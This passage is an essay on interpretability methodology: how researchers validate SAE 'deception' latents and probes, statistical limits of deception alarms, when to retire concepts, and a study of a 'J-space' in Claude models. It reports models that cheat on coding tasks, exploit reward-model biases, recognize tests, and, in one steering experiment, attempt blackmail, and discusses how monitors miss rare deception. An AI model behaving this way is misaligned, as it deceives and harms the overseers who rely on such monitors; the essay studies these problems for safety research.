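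This fragility is a problem for labels as well as control. Automatic labels are based only on the texts that activate a latent, so Anthropic's researchers used steering to check some labels. If steering works only at a well-chosen layer and strength, a few successful demonstrations are weak evidence that a label is right.

Ronge and colleagues conclude that SAE methods are often too unreliable for safety-critical uses. They recommend focusing on reliably predicting and controlling a model's output instead of interpreting its internal representations. The pragmatists recommend something similar, but Ronge and colleagues reached their view by criticising a method's practical results.

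Pragmatists accept that proxies can mislead. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark yet miss every case of strategic deception. The team recommends continuing to look for ways a method could do well on the proxy without serving the goal, testing on different kinds of data, and replacing the proxy when it stops being informative. A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, researchers can use their explanation to predict the effect of a new intervention, then check the prediction.

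They can also point out that a complete account of how a large model works is still far off. Joshi and colleagues want guarantees that a method has found the right variables. Such guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that whether those assumptions hold in deployment is an open question. A developer who has to decide this year whether to release a model may do better with a well-tested probe than with a guarantee that may not apply.

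### What each use requires

Joshi and colleagues accept that a method without such guarantees might be good enough for exploration, but not for safety-critical deployment. Whether an unreal concept is good enough depends on how much its users rely on it without checking.

Researchers who use a concept to generate hypotheses check each one by other means, so a false lead wastes time but needn't affect their conclusions. Laplace found the right correction to the speed of sound by thinking about caloric. A wrongly labelled latent can help in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who read the texts that activated it could have noticed the mistake and learned from it.

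An SAE is much less useful for showing that something is absent. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, no single latent detected harmful intent, though an ordinary probe detected it almost perfectly. An auditor who looked only for a suspicious latent could have wrongly concluded that harmful intent was absent.

An alarm for inputs like those already tested requires more, because nobody will check most of its verdicts. But what it requires is statistical. Suppose a company tests a deception alarm on $n$ cases drawn at random from its model's ordinary use, knows the right answer for each, and finds no errors. If the alarm's true error rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. That chance is 5% when:

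$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad p = \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 cases, the company can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm an error would do. The calculation doesn't depend on what the alarm's direction represents, so it would be just as valid if the direction tracked role-play or punctuation. It does require future cases to come from the same mix as the tested ones, so the company would have to repeat the test whenever the model or its users changed.

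The same calculation shows why the alarm offers little assurance about rare cases. Suppose one case in 100,000 is a kind of deception that the alarm always misses. A sample of 3,000 cases has about a 97% chance of containing none of these, and missing every one would add only 0.001 percentage points to the error rate. The company could therefore pass its test honestly and have no protection against the cases it most wanted to catch.

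The sample doesn't include situations that have never occurred. To expect the alarm to work in them, the company needs a reason to think that the direction will still correlate with deception. It would have one if the direction represented deception and the model couldn't deceive anyone without using it, but not if the two only happened to correlate in the cases tested. The living-room latent was an excellent detector in English, but its label was the only reason to expect it to work in French. The label was wrong, and more testing in English couldn't have revealed this.

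Even if the feature is real, the alarm could miss deception, because a model may have several routes to the same behaviour and a new situation could make it use one that the alarm doesn't cover. To trust the alarm, researchers need evidence about how the model deceives as well as evidence that the feature exists.

Pragmatists can narrow the gap by constructing rare situations and testing the alarm on them, so that similar situations will resemble ones already tested. This is probably the best method available now, but it works only for situations that researchers can think of and build convincingly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become good at recognizing tests.

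## How should researchers decide whether to keep, narrow, split or retire a concept?

A pragmatist can put off asking whether deception is a real feature until an alarm that relies on it starts to fail. The company using the alarm then has to decide whether it found a real feature and described it badly or never found one, and the same results often fit both explanations.

### Misdescribed or unreal?

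Suppose a latent labelled "deception" turns out to activate on short stories as well as lies. One researcher concludes that the deception feature is broader than people thought. Another concludes that there is no deception feature, only a latent for made-up content. Both accept the same activation data, so it isn't obvious what they disagree about.

Stephen Stich, who had argued alongside Ramsey and Garon that people might have no beliefs, later decided that such questions were much harder than he had assumed. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), he pointed out that eliminativists infer "there are no beliefs" from "our theory of beliefs is badly wrong", and that this step depends on how words refer. On a descriptive theory of reference, a word refers to whatever fits most of what people say about it, so if the theory is bad enough, the word refers to nothing. On a causal theory, a word refers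 to whatever people were in contact with when they began to use it, however badly they described it. "Phlogiston" refers to nothing on the descriptive theory, but on the causal theory Priestley may well have been referring to hydrogen when he used the word for the gas in his vessel.

Stich doubted that finding the correct theory of reference could settle what exists. If such a theory only records people's intuitions about the word "refers", it is hard to see why those intuitions should determine what exists. If it describes a relation that is useful to some science, several relations may be equally useful. He suggested that scientists sometimes settle these questions partly by negotiation, and that there may be nothing deeper that makes one answer right.

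Scientists don't need a theory of reference to see that atoms survived and phlogiston did not, because nearly all the old claims carried over in the first case and nearly none in the second. The deception latent is in between, and the choice of what to call it may be partly a convention. But the choice still matters, because people who keep a word tend to keep drawing the conclusions that came with it. Anyone who still calls the latent "deception" will expect the model to lie less when they turn it down. Researchers can test that expectation without deciding what "deception" refers to, and the results should count for more than the choice of word.

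### When the instances have too little in common

Edouard Machery gave a different reason for retiring a concept in *Doing without Concepts* (2009). Psychologists use "concept" for at least three kinds of knowledge. A person's concept of a dog might be a prototype (a summary of what dogs are typically like), a set of memories of particular dogs, or a theory of why dogs behave as they do. Machery thought people have all three. He wanted to retire the term "concept" because the three have so little in common that findings about one rarely hold for the others. He also thought the term did harm by leading psychologists to argue for decades over whether concepts are prototypes or memories of examples.

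The test of a concept is whether studying some of its instances tells us what to expect of the rest. A concept can fail this test even when the things it refers to exist.

Critics such as Daniel Weiskopf replied that a varied class can still support generalisations at a coarser level. All three kinds of knowledge help people to sort things and plan, and psychologists may need a word for whatever does that. Scientists can also keep a general term as a heading after they split it. Brain surgery in the 1950s left a patient known as H.M. unable to form new memories of events. Brenda Milner found that he still got better from day to day at tracing a star in a mirror, though he didn't remember having done it before. Psychologists now treat memory for events and memory for skills as different systems, but they still use "memory" as the general term for both.

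Henry Taylor and Peter Vickers (2017) argued that a fragmented term can cause confusion in one debate and be harmless in another, so they recommend dropping it only from the debates where it causes confusion. That seems right for "feature". An engineer can use the word loosely when describing a dashboard, but two theorists who disagree about whether features are real should probably replace it with the definition each has in mind.

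Researchers can apply Machery's test to kinds of deception. Suppose that a probe trained on concealment scores 0.90 on concealment but 0.60 on lies told under pressure, and that a probe trained on those lies shows the reverse. That is some evidence for splitting the concept, but narrow training data could also be the cause, so researchers should also train one probe on both kinds. If it does as well as the two separate probes, splitting the concept gains nothing. The case for two concepts is much stronger if the joint probe does worse and an intervention can reduce concealment without affecting lies told under pressure, much as H.M.'s surgery impaired some kinds of memory and spared others.

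### Explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also proposes general standards for judging interpretability explanations. It begins with two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid but contradictory accounts of how a network performs it. To choose between such accounts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science. These are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, as distinct from properties that researchers happen to value.

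Several of the virtues have simple definitions in terms of probability. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation $E$ gives to the data it was built to fit, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that nobody had when they proposed it. Co-explanation measures how much an explanation ties observations together:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(x_1, x_2 \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E)\,P(x_2 \mid E)}$$

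Let $x_1$ be the finding that a latent is active on English lies and $x_2$ the finding that it is active on French ones. Suppose an explanation gives each finding a 50% chance but implies that they are either both true or both false. Its score is $\log_2(0.5/0.25)$, or 1 bit. An explanation that implies the two findings are independent scores 0.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give particular weight to fruitfulness, simplicity and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve this balance of accuracy against complexity:

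$$\log_2 P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

Here $k(E)$ is the length of the explanation in bits. Suppose "this latent detects deception" is right about 90 of 100 replies, and we let it predict each with 90% confidence. The log-probability of the data is then:

$$90\log_2 0.9 + 10\log_2 0.1 \approx -46.9 \text{ bits}$$

Eight of the ten errors turn out to be in fiction. If we add "except in fiction", the explanation is right 98 times, and with 98% confidence the figure becomes −14.1 bits, a gain of about 33. Specifying this exception out of 1,000 equally short ones we might have tried takes about 10 bits, so the change is worth making. If the eight errors had nothing in common, we could only list them. Picking out 8 replies from 100 takes about 37 bits, which is more than we gain, so by the same formula the list would not be worth adding.

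The result depends on how we measure simplicity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an open question. In the coloured shapes example, the usual sparsity penalty favours nine latents, one for each combination. Naming a colour and a shape takes as many bits with six latents ($\log_2 3 + \log_2 3 \approx 3.17$) as with nine ($\log_2 9$), but six directions take less space to write down, so the total description is shorter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that replacing sparsity with description length avoided unwanted splitting and gave a principled way to choose an SAE's size. But the network may not compute with the shortest description of its activations.

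Ayonrinde and Jaburi find faults in the main existing methods. SAE explanations may be too easy to vary, because some latents hardly affect the model's output and researchers often enlarge an SAE without a clear reason. Researchers usually study circuits one at a time, without general principles for predicting which circuits to expect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs more highly. In this method, a program uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the model. A faithful explanation gives a higher guaranteed accuracy with a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

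The virtues help compare explanations, but they don't tell us when to drop a concept that many explanations share. Before applying them, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to refer to real entities in the model, and whether the entities are real is what is in dispute here. The virtues can also conflict, as when a more accurate explanation is less simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say no list of criteria can be complete.

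### An order for the tests

The criteria and the earlier evidence suggest an order in which to test a concept:

1. Write down what the concept is for, and which result would make you stop using it for that purpose.
2. Run the same analysis on a null model that lacks what the concept describes.
3. Look for the same thing with a method that has different biases.
4. Predict cases that differ in kind from the ones used to find it, including the effects of interventions.
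5. Compare it with the simplest rival that could explain the same successes, such as a count of words.
6. If you have changed the concept to deal with a failure, check that the new version predicts something that the old one did not.

Writing down the refuting result before seeing the data takes almost no effort, and doing it honestly afterwards is much harder. Null models come early because there is little point in explaining a success that a random network also achieves. A second method is useful only if its sources of error differ from the first method's, as they did among Perrin's methods. The check on repairs comes last because it applies only after something has gone wrong.

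A concept can also fail a test because the test is weak. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a feature exists, and three independent searches fail to find it. If each search would find a real feature 80% of the time and report an unreal one 10% of the time, the odds fall to:

$$\left(\frac{0.2}{0.9}\right)^3 \approx 0.011$$

That leaves about a 1% chance that the feature exists. If each search would find a real feature only 20% of the time, the same three failures leave a 41% chance. So before retiring a concept, researchers should plant a known feature in a similar network and check how often the method finds it.

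The results will usually fit one of these patterns:

| Pattern of results | What to do |
|---|---|
| The concept passes every test that its use depends on | Keep it |
| It works in a range that someone can specify before testing new cases, and fails outside it | Narrow it |
| It works for several groups of cases, but findings about one group don't carry over to the others | Split it |
| It predicts well, but interventions fail or a rival explains its success | Keep it only as a tool |
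| It does no better than null models and simple rivals in tests that would probably have found it | Retire it |

We should apply the table to the smallest thing that could be at fault, such as a label or a method, before applying it to the concept.

### What a mistake would cost

The tests rarely give a certain answer, so the decision also depends on the cost of being wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the concept is real in the sense that a given use requires. Researchers should retire it for that use when:

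$$(1-p) \times \text{cost of wrongly keeping it} > p \times \text{cost of wrongly dropping it}$$

For illustration, suppose $p$ is 0.7, and a company plans to remove a "deception" direction and then trust the model with sensitive work. Wrongly keeping the concept would mean a loss of 10 units, and wrongly retiring it a loss of 2. The expected loss is $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ from keeping it and $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$ from retiring it, so the company should retire the concept for this use. Now suppose researchers only want ideas for experiments, and a false lead would mean a loss of 1 unit. The expected loss from keeping the concept is then 0.3, and from retiring it still 1.4, so they should keep it on the same evidence.

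Solving for $p$ gives the point at which the decision changes:

$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of wrongly keeping}}{\text{cost of wrongly keeping} + \text{cost of wrongly dropping}}$$

For the company this is 10/12, or about 0.83, and for the researchers it is 1/3.

The company could also run another test. Suppose a real feature passes it 95% of the time and an unreal one 10% of the time. A pass would raise $p$ from 0.7 to 0.96, and a failure would lower it to 0.11, so the company would now follow the result. Its expected cost falls from 1.4 to:

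$$0.3 \times 0.10 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 0.05 \times 2 = 0.37$$

The test is therefore worth about 1 unit to the company. By the same calculation it is worth 0.2 to the researchers looking for ideas, so it makes sense to test a concept more thoroughly when more depends on it.

Nobody can measure $p$ this precisely, and a company with a product to release may be tempted to choose a convenient value. Calculating $p^*$ first helps, because if every reasonable estimate of $p$ falls on one side of it, the exact value of $p$ doesn't matter.

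### A "deception" latent

No single latent has been through all these tests, but researchers have run most of them on one "deception" latent or another.

If the model uses such a latent to deceive, turning it down should reduce lying. *The Secret Agenda* found that it did not, though the model may have had other ways to produce the same lie.

A researcher who picks the best of 70,000 latents should compare it with the best latent from a null model, such as a partly random SAE like those of Korznikov and colleagues, not with a typical one.

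Latents may fail on new kinds of text, as deception probes do. The latents in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* were also active when a prompt told the model to deceive, so they may represent the instruction rather than the deception itself.

A defender could narrow the label to "instructed to deceive". This is a good repair because it leads to two new predictions. The latent should be active when the model receives such an instruction but refuses and tells the truth, and inactive when the model lies without an instruction. If both predictions hold, researchers should keep the latent under its new name. It could help them find prompts that request deception, but not catch a model that deceives without being told to. If neither holds, they should drop the label and use the latent, at most, to find texts worth reading. In both cases, they would keep the concept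 of deception itself.

### The J-space

The concept of a J-space dates only from July 2026, when Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Anthropic's Claude models hold the concepts they are reasoning with in a small, privileged part of their activations.

To find it, they measured how activations affect what a model might say later. If we nudge an activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the final layer's activations at that token and later ones shift slightly. A matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian, records how much. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over 1,000 texts:

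$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Another matrix in the model, $W_U$, turns a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is therefore a direction for one token. An activation with a large projection onto the "spider" direction tends to make the model output "spider" at some point. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

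There are more tokens than dimensions, so some mixture of these directions could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations one can build from non-negative amounts of only a few directions, usually at most 25. The J-space part of the activations never accounts for more than 10% of their variance.

The claim that the model reasons with this small part could easily have been wrong. If it had been, changing the J-space part would not have affected the model's conclusions, or changing the other 90% would have affected them just as much.

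Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's "spider" and "ant" components, the answer changed to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

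They then built directions for the unspoken concepts without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part on 90 prompts:

| What the experimenters swapped | Share of answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
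| The J-space part of the averaged directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space components held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part contained only about 10–15% of each direction's variance, so this result is strong evidence that it matters for reasoning. A similar experiment on what the model says when asked to name something is weaker evidence, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says.

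Gurnee and colleagues used several controls. They found a small set of attention heads (components that copy information between tokens) that seemed to relay the contents of the J-space. Switching these off cut the rate at which the model reported an artificially inserted concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. They also used comparison models to check particular readings. For example, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top J-lens words in a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, even on unrelated questions, but not in a version trained without that goal.

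However, a good null can't show that the words mean what they seem to mean. In another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the J-lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of ordinary answers. Gurnee and colleagues read this as deceptive intent, but the words may partly reflect the documents about cheating that the model had trained on. They already appeared after that training, before the model had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning.

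Anthropic invited outside comments, which Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. They pointed out that this happens abruptly in people, so a faint image either reaches awareness or doesn't. They proposed testing whether ambiguous inputs affect the J-space in the same all-or-nothing way.

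The paper now includes such a test. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model blends of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it settled on one country or the other. The prediction succeeded in a new case, but the whole activation showed the same switch, and the J-space developed it only somewhat more quickly. So the result is better evidence that the model changes how it processes ambiguity than that the J-space has a special role.

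Other predictions partly failed. If many processes read the J-space, replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the J-space, and they worked poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or may represent them in directions that don't match single tokens. The second suggestion could become a progressive repair if better directions for numbers made the swaps work.

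A more worrying repair concerns which tasks need the J-space. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made the model name the wrong language when asked about a Spanish passage, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space serves flexible reasoning and not automatic processing. They admit that they can't predict which tasks will need it, and suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing the J-space. That definition would make their conclusion impossible to refute, much as redefining "polyhedron" to exclude counterexamples can save Euler's formula.

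The J-lens did better than two older, simpler methods of reading words from activations, both at finding known intermediate concepts and at changing answers. In his commentary, Neel Nanda considered whether the "France" direction might work only because it resembles "Paris". He thinks this unlikely, because swapping the intermediate concept takes effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. But when his team replicated the work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts. Nanda is less convinced by an experiment in which removing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" led Claude to attempt blackmail in 13 of 180 trials, compared with none before. The removal may have stopped the model from writing that the scenario was a test, which would have affected what it wrote next.

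Nanda separates four claims that the paper makes together. They don't all deserve the same treatment:

| Claim | What to do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models store intermediate results in a form that many later steps can use | Keep | Swaps redirect reasoning, and the core results replicate in another model |
| The J-space contains those results | Narrow | It covers concepts with single-token names, in the middle layers, for tasks that nobody can yet specify in advance |
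| J-lens words reveal a model's hidden reasoning | Keep only as a tool | The words suggest hypotheses but can mislead, and some are uninterpretable |
| Models have a global workspace | Split | There is evidence of broadcasting and limited capacity, but a transformer lacks the brain's feedback loops |

Nanda accepts that there is a "cognitive space", regards the J-space as an approximation to it, and takes no firm position on the comparison with the brain. The verdicts on the J-space and the workspace are not his.

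Splitting the workspace claim would also prevent some overstatement. Anthropic wrote in its summary that without its J-space Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". In the experiments, removing the strongest J-space components made the model much worse at answering multi-step questions, translating and writing sonnets. But it still did much better on maths problems when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly.

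Here too, the decision depends on how much harm an error would do in each use. A misleading J-lens word does little harm if an auditor checks every lead. A developer who took the absence of words like "trick" as proof that a model had no hidden plan could make a serious mistake, because a well-practised plan might bypass the J-space and a complicated one might have no single-token name. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring the J-space is enough.

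### Can a rule say when to give up?

Kuhn would have doubted that any procedure could settle these cases. He thought scientists choose between theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi also list as virtues. But he regarded these as values rather than rules, so two scientists can share all five and still disagree because they weigh them differently or apply them differently to the same theory. Kuhn thought this disagreement was useful, because if everyone followed one rule, they would all abandon an old theory at once, or all ignore a new one, and nobody would find out whether the choice was a mistake.

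Feyerabend went further in *Against Method* (1975), arguing that for any methodological rule, there are circumstances in which science does better by breaking it. His main example was Galileo's defence of a moving Earth. Critics said that if the Earth turned, a stone dropped from a tower should land far to the west, because the ground would move east while the stone fell. At Pisa the ground moves at about 336 metres per second, and a stone takes about 3.2 seconds to fall 50 metres, so it should land about a kilometre away, but it lands at the foot of the tower. A strict rule to abandon any theory that observations appear to refute would have required Galileo to give up. He instead argued that the stone shares the Earth's motion, and it took a new physics to show that he was right.

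This is a good objection to a rule about what researchers may study, but the cost rule applies to relying on a concept for a particular use. Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it, and a scientist can reasonably pursue a theory that nobody should yet accept. Galileo, for example, would have been wise to keep working on the idea that the Earth moves even when nobody should have relied on it to navigate a ship. Similarly, a company can stop using SAE latents to certify its models while some researchers continue to improve SAEs, and it can change its mind if they succeed.

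Kuhn's point about judgement still holds, but the procedure can limit disagreement. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that a deception feature is real and another thinks 90%. With the company's costs, the threshold for relying on the feature is 83%, so they disagree about whether to use it. The extra test described above would lead them to the same decision. If the feature passes, their estimates rise to 96% and 99%, and both will keep it. If it fails, they fall to 11% and 33%, and both will retire it. The researchers would still have to agree beforehand on the costs and the test's reliability, and no rule can guarantee that they will.
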